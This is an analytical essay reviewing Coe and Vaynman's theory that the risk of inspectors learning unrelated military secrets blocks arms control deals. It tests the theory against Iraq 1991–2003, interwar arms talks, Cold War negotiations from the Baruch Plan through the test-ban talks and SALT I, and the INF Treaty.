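The trade-off is most severe when the thing to be inspected shares a site with other secrets, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" with it. They compare two possible bans. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, would need inspectors at reactors and enrichment plants, which are few and large and work slowly. A ban on turning that material into bombs would need inspectors at many military bases, because the work is quick, small in scale and can be mistaken for tests of ordinary explosives. The second ban would be far harder to agree on, since inspectors would see much more of the armed forces.

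The risk of allowing access also depends on the kind of state. In a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites, much of what inspectors could learn is already in the newspapers. Where the army owns the sites and the government controls the press, inspectors might discover how corrupt the government is or how divided the officers are. Coe and Vaynman think the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran fits this pattern. It provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a hole in the agreement, but Coe and Vaynman reply that including the bases might have made it too dangerous for Iran to accept, because access to them could have given the United States targets.

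*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a later article that builds on the model, examines how inspection tools affect the trade-off. A host can decide where an inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, but it can't control everything he sees. Even if it confiscated his notes, it wouldn't know what he remembered. A fixed camera is easier to limit because the two states can agree on where it points and how sharp the picture is. However, the host also needs to be sure that the camera records only what they agreed. Proving that may require the monitoring state to explain how its equipment works, which could reveal its own secrets.

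Inspection exposes some sensitive information whatever tools are used. To check that a weapon is absent from every military base, A needs a list of B's bases, and in a war A could use that list to choose targets. A needs more access to be confident if B gets better at concealing forbidden weapons, but B can more safely grant that access if it gets better at shielding unrelated secrets.

Verification by satellite avoids this problem. State A photographs state B's bases whether or not there is a treaty, so A learns nothing new about them by using the same pictures to check a treaty. This is why deals that don't require on-site access can succeed between states that would never admit each other's inspectors.

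### Iraq, 1991–2003

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq's dispute with the United States over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq disarmed. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. The United States still invaded in 2003, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so largely to end programs that no longer existed. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed and proved it.

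A closed deal was not possible. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the scientists who could restart the work. It had also hidden much of its nuclear program from American intelligence, and it kept hiding parts of that program and most of its biological program for years after the war. The hidden work came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 2002 American agencies believed that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but they reasoned that a government so good at concealment would leave little.

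An open deal would have needed inspectors in the places where Iraq could plausibly hide weapons. Saddam's palaces were large and numerous enough to be among them, but he also lived there, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed to enter the Special Security Office's buildings and question its staff, because the office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. This is an extreme form of colocation, since the people who knew whether the weapons were gone also knew how to reach the president.

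Saddam had good reason to worry about who might use what the inspectors learned. Throughout the period, the United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated some of the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured audio recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where access might have done so.

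In principle, a neutral inspector can solve the problem by telling A only whether B is complying. Coe and Vaynman list this as one way to ease the trade-off, but B has to believe that its enemy can't infiltrate the neutral body. They give Iraq, where the inspectors worked for the United Nations rather than Washington, as an example of how this can fail.

Senior American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof that it had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might also be protecting itself. "Misreading Intentions", a 2006 CIA review of the agency's own mistakes, faulted analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behavior "through an Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012), which obtained the paper. In Time magazine's blunter summary, the CIA believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about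 them before. Refusal therefore increased American suspicion, which led to demands for more of the access that Saddam feared.

It is less certain that the trade-off was the main reason for Iraq's behavior. Coe and Vaynman take most of their evidence about Saddam's motives from another scholar's study of Iraqi records. They reject the common view that he was bluffing to deter Iran because, they argue, the records contradict it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to continue whether they confessed more or kept denying, and that they also struggled to control their own subordinates. In the model, A rewards B for complying, but a government that doubts it will ever get the reward has little reason to comply, even if inspectors could learn nothing dangerous. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that obstruction carried little risk.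 Iraq could delay inspectors for an hour or two while it "cleansed" a site, and could expect at worst more sanctions and very limited military strikes.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. Whether they are right depends on why the United States invaded, which historians still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which believes the government mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which believes it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, proof of disarmament might have removed the public case for war without removing the motive.

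The claim that enough inspection could have satisfied Washington has a further weakness. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and settled the question at modest cost. Its work shows that inspectors with complete freedom could find the truth. But they had that freedom because Saddam's government had fallen, so inspections could no longer endanger it.

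### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The second test compares several kinds of weapon among the same countries in the same period. Between the world wars, treaties signed at Washington and London limited the size, total tonnage and gun caliber of the great powers' large warships, and held down naval competition until the mid-1930s. The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces at repeated conferences but agreed on none.

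The naval treaties had no inspectors and didn't need any, because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and a spy or a newspaper reporter could hardly miss one. The British Admiralty thought that on the number of ships and the size of their guns "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". A navy could have slightly exceeded its tonnage limit without anyone noticing, but an excess large enough to matter would have been obvious. In the model's terms, the temptation to cheat was low and τ was high without any access.

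Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly by recalling men who had already served. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, and some officials feared that airliners themselves could become bombers. The American government ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began.

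Inspectors could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, including the line between civil and military aviation, and both the British and the French thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections for any limit on land or air forces. Britain refused them for itself because its stocks of some war materials had become dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly feared that on-site inspection would show Japan too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

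Britain's case does not fit neatly into a model with only two states, because the government was hiding its weakness from a friend as well as from possible enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and its ministers worried that inspections would show the French that the promise was worthless. Inspection would still have endangered the inspected state, but the danger lay in how its allies would respond to what they learned.

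Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the conference records or the internal British and American discussions that a wish to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones decided the outcome, though it could also explain the same pattern. The delegates tried to agree on which weapons were offensive, but each country argued that the ones it relied on were defensive.

The comparison between ships and aircraft is more persuasive than the one with Iraq because the countries, the period and much of the diplomacy were the same, while ease of observation differed. But the supervision of Germany, like the work of the Iraq Survey Group, involved very intrusive inspection of a defeated country that had no power to refuse. Neither case shows that a strong state would accept the same treatment, and the model explains why one might not.

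States could also have avoided inspection by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military, though none did. Spies could easily have checked such a ban, since there would have been no civilian factories in which to hide military ones, but it would have meant giving up cars and trucks. Coe and Vaynman mention this in a footnote as a kind of deal their model leaves out.

### Objections

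Many scholars of arms control have thought that domestic politics is the main obstacle to agreements. In their view, governments usually know how to check an agreement and fail to reach one because they cannot get it past their own legislatures, armed forces or parties. They see worries about espionage as one more argument for opponents.

Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off causes the domestic quarrel. If inspection carried no risk, both governments could end the quarrel by adopting whatever monitoring the most suspicious hawk wanted. Because inspection does carry a risk, each side refuses access that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

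This works for hawks who want proof, but not for those who demand it only to block a treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, by agreement if they can. This holds in their model, where the states can divide the disputed benefits in any proportion, so A can always compensate B for accepting an inferior position. Real governments often can't do this. A legislature might refuse to give up territory or lift sanctions in return for a limit on another state's weapons. Domestic politics can therefore block agreements even when the trade-off between transparency and security doesn't, although this doesn't mean it usually does.

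The model also makes several simplifications. B either opens to inspection or stays closed, though real states negotiate how many inspectors may come and with how much notice. Coe and Vaynman argue that including degrees of openness wouldn't matter, because no degree works when the trade-off is severe. They treat arming as a yes-or-no choice and ignore the cost of running inspections, which they think is usually trivial beside the cost of weapons. They also leave out false alarms, and concede that frequent ones would make deals harder to keep, since a state might be punished for cheating when it had complied.

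A more serious assumption is that both sides know everything except whether B is secretly arming, including how dangerous A's inspectors are to B. But in Coe and Vaynman's own account of Iraq, the United States was largely unaware of how much the inspections threatened Saddam, so it mistook his fear of a coup for a sign that he was hiding weapons. A model in which A could misjudge why B refuses inspections might produce more wars than theirs does, and might also leave room for deals that better information would make possible. For instance, if Washington had understood Saddam's fear, it could have offered to keep its spies out of the inspection teams, though he might not have believed it.

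The evidence comes from only three settings: Iraq, the years between the wars, and the Cold War, from which Coe and Vaynman take four negotiations. They chose these for variety. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the settings matter. But they are still few, and the trade-off could be less important in the many smaller rivalries that the paper leaves out.

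The reasoning also risks being circular, because the theory can't be proved wrong if the only sign that a trade-off was severe is that the talks failed. Coe and Vaynman avoid this by quoting what officials wrote about the risks of inspection during the negotiations. That works well for Britain, whose cabinet papers are open, but less well for closed governments, whose records survive only in part. A stronger test would rate the sensitivity of each side's secrets before looking at whether the talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman propose a similar test for future research. Rivals with open societies can watch each other without much help and have fewer secrets to lose, so if the theory is right, pairs of open rivals should make more arms control agreements than pairs in which one or both are closed.

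## Soviet and American resistance to inspection, 1946 to 1985

For most of the Cold War, the United States generally asked for inspectors and the Soviet Union refused them, which is how both governments presented the dispute in public. But declassified papers show that American officials worried about what Soviet inspectors would learn, and that Soviet leaders sometimes accepted inspection or asked for it.

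### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations had set up a commission to ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. On June 14 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international agency to control the technology. His speech, *The Baruch Plan*, cited the commission's mandate to provide "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means". Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for violating the agreement.

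Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a cable from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Only the United States had any stocks. Each country would also punish violators within its own borders, according to a newspaper report from that July (Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*).

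American delegates attacked the Soviet position because it contained nothing about international control. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, also considered this a weakness. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces a collection of Stalin's telegrams, reports that he warned his superiors in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. On November 7 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy, which would be permanent, should be separate from inspection of general arms reductions, which would be temporary.

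By the end of 1946, both governments officially favored inspection, but they disagreed about who would control the inspectors and whether to eliminate the bombs or establish controls first. In late December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb program, explains that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while its own army was rapidly demobilizing, and would not surrender its main deterrent without adequate controls. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records an opposing complaint, apparently from the Soviet side, that the United States insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union proposed some, then treated it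 as less important.

Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, which is exactly what inspectors looking for secret atomic work would have sought. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, most needed to protect his own safety in the 1990s, which the inspectors had no mandate to investigate. Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. It is therefore doubtful that either side wanted the Baruch Plan, which makes it poor evidence that secrets prevent agreements both sides want. It better supports the idea that a government can add inspection to a proposal because its silence on the subject looks bad.

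### The CIA estimate of 1951

Five years later the CIA studied a more modest idea, a mutual count of armed forces, including atomic weapons, that would proceed in phases as a first step toward limits. The agency expected each side to pick up collateral information from the count. The conclusions of its *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* begin with the conviction that the Soviet Union would enter any such agreement "in bad faith" and carry it out the same way.

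The CIA recommended strict limits on what inspectors could see, even though a government that expects the other side to cheat might want full access. Both countries would exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons from inspection. Inspectors would mostly check numbers, types and sizes, and would not examine performance data. Inspection would begin with the least sensitive information, and each step would take place in both countries at the same time.

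The agency accepted that these limits would reduce the intelligence it gathered. Coe and Vaynman quote a passage from the body of the estimate where the agency explains that more frequent and thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but would also reveal more American secrets. The agency called minimizing the risk to the United States and compelling Soviet disclosure "largely contradictory" aims.

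The CIA expected Soviet secrecy to give the United States an advantage only in the early phases of inspection. The Americans would learn a great deal from a simple count of tanks and aircraft, while Soviet officials would learn little that was new. The danger would grow as inspectors began examining the weapons, because the United States relied on better technology to offset Soviet numbers. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. It also doubted that even its own cautious scheme would work, since inspectors might learn in an early phase what the United States meant to withhold until a later one.

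Suppose an agreement allows each side 10,000 tanks and lets inspectors count them but not examine them. Each side can be fairly sure how many tanks the other has, but either could replace old tanks with much better ones and stay within the limit. Protecting secrets therefore limits what an agreement can cover as well as how well anyone can check it.

The CIA's estimate was advisory and did not bind the government. Still, the analysts who were most certain of Soviet cheating also drew up the restrictions on inspectors. This was not necessarily hypocritical, because both recommendations followed from treating the Soviet Union as dangerous.

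### Open Skies, staged disarmament and Antarctica

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from aircraft. The Soviet Union rejected it, claiming that the flights would be used for spying. Regular photography could have helped guard against surprise attack, since preparations for a large one would be hard to hide. But the proposal limited no weapons, so the photographs would have provided warning and intelligence without verifying any arms agreement. The exchange would also have favored the United States, because Soviet agents could already buy detailed American maps, while American planners knew little about where the Soviet Union kept its bombers and factories.

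Despite the Soviet refusal, the United States began photographing Soviet territory from U-2 spy planes in 1956, and on May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot one down. Negotiators had hoped to settle the remaining questions about a nuclear test ban at a summit in Paris that month. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that the incident ended any chance of doing so.

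In a 1959 disarmament proposal to the UN General Assembly, which Coe and Vaynman quote, the Soviet Union acknowledged that disarmament needed inspectors with access to military sites. But it feared that, until disarmament was complete, the other side might use what the inspectors learned "to the detriment of national security". It proposed to disarm in stages and allow more inspection as the weapons disappeared.

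The Soviet argument for disarming before inspection was reasonable, because a list of missile bases is of little use for choosing targets once the missiles are gone. But the United States would have had to destroy many of its own weapons before it could properly check whether the Soviet Union was destroying any. Inspecting first, as the United States preferred, would have exposed Soviet bases while American bombers could still reach them. Each government favored the order that put the risk on the other. They had disagreed in much the same way in 1946. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, was still arguing that disarmament must come before inspection when the test-ban talks resumed in late 1961.

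In December 1959, the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent and lets countries with inspection rights send observers to any station at any time. Moscow thus accepted in Antarctica roughly the access it was refusing at home. Coe and Vaynman point out that these inspections did not threaten Soviet military secrets, and conclude that Moscow did not refuse inspection elsewhere out of unfamiliarity, principle or ideology.

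The Antarctic case shows that Moscow did not object to foreign inspectors in all circumstances. It is weaker evidence of how much risk Moscow would have accepted for an important agreement, because there was little in Antarctica to hide and little reason for either side to cheat. Inspectors at research stations there would not have met ordinary Soviet citizens either. American analysts believed that the Soviet leadership had a political objection to inspectors at home as well as a military one. A top-secret 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) described this as a "fundamental objection" to any source of authority on Soviet territory that the leadership did not control.

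### Earthquakes and explosions

The longest argument about inspection concerned nuclear tests. Fallout had alarmed people around the world in the 1950s, and in 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Aircraft can detect a test in the atmosphere by collecting its radioactive debris thousands of miles away. A test deep underground may release almost no debris, so it has to be detected mainly by its tremor, which can be hard to distinguish from the many natural ones.

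Seismologists can often distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake by how the ground moves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other along a fault. Depending on their direction from the source, some stations first record a push away from it and others a pull toward it. The sliding also produces strong sideways waves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces relatively weak sideways waves. Depth also helps, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

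These clues work best when the signal is strong. A weak tremor's first movement can disappear among the vibrations from wind, waves and traffic, and a distant station may miss it entirely. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. Trying to detect smaller tests therefore means having many more tremors to explain, with less information about each.

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out what monitoring could achieve. They concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen kilotons. Their report was vague about who would work at the posts and how an international body would decide that a tremor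 required a visit. Soon afterward new American data suggested that the scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford write that this conclusion was mistaken, but it made the negotiations harder at the time.

Critics of a ban also worried that a country could hide a test by hanging the bomb in the middle of a very large underground cavity. A bomb buried tightly in rock crushes and melts the rock around it and sends a strong wave through the earth. In a cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so its pressure on them is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back without breaking, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Specialists call this decoupling. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome and found that the cavity weakened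 the signal by a factor of about 70. If the same factor applied to a five-kiloton test, it would look like an explosion of about 70 tons, small enough to disappear among minor earthquakes and quarry blasts.

Muffling a test is difficult in practice. A bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity, the tester must get rid of the excavated rock or salt without attracting attention, and radioactive gas may leak out. But an opponent of the ban only had to show that cheating was possible. An inspection team that reached the right place could settle many doubtful cases by looking for disturbed ground and drilling for radioactive debris, which earthquakes don't leave behind.

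### Three inspections or seven

ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history of the negotiations, attributes the failure to ban all tests in 1963 to disagreement over inspections. The United States believed it could not identify a significant number of underground events from their seismic signals alone, and therefore needed a limited number of inspections each year to detect or deter cheating. The Soviet Union claimed that each country's own instruments were enough to verify a ban.

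In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections a year, a figure based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden one test among them each year, inspectors had chosen tremors at random, and a visit to the right one had always found the evidence, the inspections would have had a one-in-five chance of catching that year's test.

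| Inspections a year | Chance of catching the test in one year | Chance of catching at least one test in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 89% |
| 7 | 7% | 52% |
| 3 | 3% | 26% |

The real chances would have differed, because inspectors would choose the tremors that looked most like explosions, and a drilling team could miss the debris. But by these numbers, the difference between three and seven inspections would matter to someone who feared a long secret program. A government might still settle for seven, because a state considering ten secret tests would face even odds of being exposed.

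The number of inspections the United States demanded fell. By the end of 1962 the administration treated eight to ten as sufficient to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how to carry them out. The following year the talks stalled with the United States asking for seven and the Soviet Union offering three. Better knowledge of earthquakes may explain some of the change, and politics clearly explains some too. In December 1962 Kennedy wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in a letter released the next month (Kennedy, 1963), that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress", so Congress was evidently one of the reasons.

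The bargaining over numbers also illustrates Nancy Gallagher's point that deciding how much verification is adequate is a political judgment. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an "imperfect" system because it would discourage cheating well enough. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the United States would be at greater risk without a ban than with one. They disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, and better seismographs could have narrowed that disagreement but not ended it.

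Some of the skeptics also opposed the ban itself. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons only through energetic testing "in all environments". An offer of 20 inspections from Khrushchev would have satisfied the senators who feared cheating, but not generals who wanted to keep testing.

Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying, and he complained that the American controls would subject Soviet defense "to the will of a third party". In his memoirs he gave a more revealing reason, that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Like the British cabinet of the 1930s, he had a shortage to hide. American analysts at the time focused on a different danger, that travel through Soviet territory would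 help the United States find targets for a first strike. Both fears could be justified, because a weak force is easier to destroy once an enemy knows where it is.

His suspicion of American motives had some basis, since Washington wanted more from inspection than help in identifying tremors. Burr and Montford found a strong conviction among American policymakers that inspection would also open Soviet society to what Eisenhower called "qualified observers". In 1962 Kennedy even considered backing a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he was fairly sure that the Soviet Union would reject it and take the blame. He nevertheless kept bargaining over the number of inspections.

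Both sides briefly hoped that machines could replace human inspectors. In September 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers, endorsed sealed automatic seismic stations, which they called "black boxes". Khrushchev welcomed the idea and mentioned two or three stations in earthquake zones. Unmanned boxes in fixed places posed little risk to the Soviet Union because they would reveal little about the country around them. But Kennedy answered in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that his scientists wanted many more, and that even then the data would leave doubt about some explosions, so a modest number of inspections would still be needed. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, noted that Americans knew very little about the characteristics of Soviet earthquakes.

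A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made matters worse. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side apparently believed afterward that the United States would accept two to four inspections a year. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. On December 19, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be the American offer. Kennedy welcomed the acceptance of inspection in principle but corrected the number, and Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower one for months. If Khrushchev had persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three inspections, he might well have felt cheated when he learned that the Americans wanted more, though the State Department's summary does not record his reaction.

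When the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer to allow some inspections and refused any. The negotiators turned to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could monitor with its own instruments, and signed it on August 5. The treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind for which Washington had demanded inspectors. It greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers made underground testing routine and went on improving their weapons.

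### The Freeze and SALT I

The following year, the United States proposed a missile freeze. The proposal failed, and officials on both sides found its inspections unacceptable. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements of 1972 limited many of the same forces without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites for the agreement and show that satellites also changed what it limited. The Freeze had been about missiles, which a country can keep in a factory, a shed or a tunnel. A missile silo is a deep hole with a heavy door, and a missile submarine is built in a large shipyard. American satellites could reliably photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The two countries also cooperated without admitting inspectors, by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites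 were there to count.

The drawback of relying on satellites was that a photograph of a closed silo shows there may be a missile inside, but not how many warheads it carries. SALT I set no limit on warheads, and both countries kept fitting several to a single missile. The number of targets each side could hit therefore grew while the number of launchers stayed within the treaty's limits. As with the CIA's proposed census in 1951, the two sides set limits only on what they could safely count.

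Better satellites allowed Washington to drop its demand for inspectors, but they don't by themselves explain why Moscow wanted SALT I after rejecting the Freeze. American satellites had been returning photographs since 1960, so what had changed by SALT I was how much officials trusted them. The military balance had also shifted. The Soviet Union had objected to a freeze while it was behind, but by 1972 it had caught up in the number of long-range missiles. Moscow might have rejected the Freeze even if the United States had offered to check it by satellite.

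Moscow proposed some inspections in 1946 and during the Freeze talks, but more often it sought the right to refuse them. In the early test-ban talks it accepted that inspections could help verify a ban, but wanted each country to be free to refuse an inspection. It took the same position when talks on chemical weapons began, and began to move away from it only in the mid-1980s. Voluntary inspections protect the host's secrets very well but give the other side little assurance, because a state that has cheated can refuse them.

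American resistance is harder to see because American officials counted on the Soviets to refuse inspection, so they spent little effort studying the risks of admitting Soviet inspectors. When they did examine those risks, as in 1951, in 1964 and in the 1984 dispute over chemical weapons, many wanted to keep inspectors out of the same kinds of places that Soviet officials did: weapons laboratories, factories and intelligence sites.

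American officials resisted some kinds of inspection more than others. In the State Department's summary of the test-ban documents, they argue about the number of inspections and whether to stop testing at all, but none objects to Soviet inspectors visiting the United States. The test ban would mostly have sent those inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors, while the Freeze would have sent them into the plants that made American warheads. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles that began in 1980, Washington asked for access to Soviet weapons plants. Moscow refused for several more years, so Washington did not have to grant the same access.

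## How the 1987 INF Treaty brought inspectors in

On December 8, 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each government let the other's officers into its missile bases to check compliance. The Soviet Union had refused such visits for most of the previous forty years, and the United States had seldom had to decide whether to accept them.

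### Missiles on trucks

The dispute began with the SS-20, a missile that the Soviet Union started deploying in 1977. The older Soviet missiles aimed at western Europe used liquid fuel, mostly stayed in one place, and took so long to prepare that American reconnaissance had some chance of noticing. The SS-20 used solid fuel and could carry three accurate warheads about 5,000 kilometers. It traveled on a truck, and its crew could keep it hidden until they raised it to fire, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a history by former American officials (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012). In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new mobile American missiles in western Europe if negotiations failed to remove the need for them. These were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles.

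Satellites had been enough for SALT I because silos cannot move. But if a satellite photographed 20 mobile SS-20 launchers at one base on Monday and 20 at another on Thursday, an analyst couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union had 40 launchers or had moved the same 20 at night. The photographs would also miss any spare missiles in storage. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1987 speech by Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, who said that the Soviets could hide mobile launchers far more easily than silos. In Coe and Vaynman's model, each side's chance of catching cheating on its own was too low for a closed deal, so a treaty would need inspectors.

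### The first round of talks

Formal talks opened in Geneva on November 30, 1981. Reagan had just proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its predecessors. Soviet negotiators wanted to keep a large SS-20 force, stop the American deployment and count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side. They walked out in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany.

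To test their theory, Coe and Vaynman compare this failure with the success of 1987. They write that the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspection in the first round. According to a history by two former Soviet officials, the Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

But the proposal probably came later. Bohlen and colleagues report that the American draft treaty of February 1982 called for strict verification without listing specific measures. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff history written for the Senate, first records detailed American inspection terms on March 12, 1987. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified papers, also dates the "any time and place" proposal to March 1987. Coe and Vaynman's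 source for the earlier date is a newspaper article from that month.

The date affects what the comparison can prove. Bohlen and colleagues list four issues that blocked agreement until late in the talks: which weapons to count, whether to include those in Asia, the range of the missiles, and the British and French forces. Inspection isn't on the list. The first round seems to have collapsed over whether American missiles would go to Europe, before the two sides had bargained over inspectors in any detail. Disagreement about inspection might have stopped a treaty later on, but it's hard to blame for the walkout.

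### The Stockholm Document

The Soviet position on inspectors first changed in a different negotiation, about conventional armies in Europe, after Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. By late summer 1986 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was openly telling military leaders that American demands for inspection were "harmless enough". Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting that August at which Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet team at the European security talks, argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The Politburo overruled him.

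The next month the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries signed the Stockholm Document. It covered large military exercises, which can look like preparations for an attack or conceal them. According to the official history of the American inspection agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), a country had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving more than 17,000 troops and invite the other signatories to observe it. Countries could also demand a "challenge inspection" by a team of four officers, and the host had no right to refuse.

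Moscow had fought for that right in the test-ban talks of the 1950s and 1960s, so this was a large concession in principle, but it was a modest one in practice. A country could make only one such inspection a year outside its own alliance, and in 1987 the signatories made five in total, including one by the United States. Four officers watching tanks cross a field also learn much less than a team inside a missile factory. Still, Akhromeyev had thought that even these inspections would reveal too much.

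### The American proposal and the American retreat

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle to exchange detailed data on their missiles, and the Soviets accepted the basic principles of verification. Soviet negotiators then avoided discussing the details for months. On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev dropped his demand that any missile treaty be tied to limits on long-range weapons and missile defense.

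Two weeks later the Americans presented their terms for inspection. Each side would declare where its missiles were and share detailed data about them. Inspectors would watch the missiles being destroyed and monitor some facilities continuously. They could also visit declared sites at short notice and demand to see undeclared places where they suspected there were missiles. *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*, a newspaper report from that week, noted that inspectors from each country might live permanently on the other's territory, which the superpowers had never agreed to before.

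The Soviet reply surprised Washington. In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, a more thorough verification system than the United States was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet draft treaty that followed included most of the American measures, though not inspection of suspect sites, and added some of its own. It would let Soviet inspectors visit privately owned factories and American bases abroad. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet negotiators, said that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the gates of missile plants, while the Soviet side would let them inside.

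Some of the Soviet demands for inspection were probably for show. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that Soviet negotiators claimed in public to be the more demanding side but couldn't explain key parts of their own proposals. Coe and Vaynman also suspect some bluffing, but the papers of a senior Soviet arms official show that his government was seriously considering inspections of missile plants before the Reykjavik summit.

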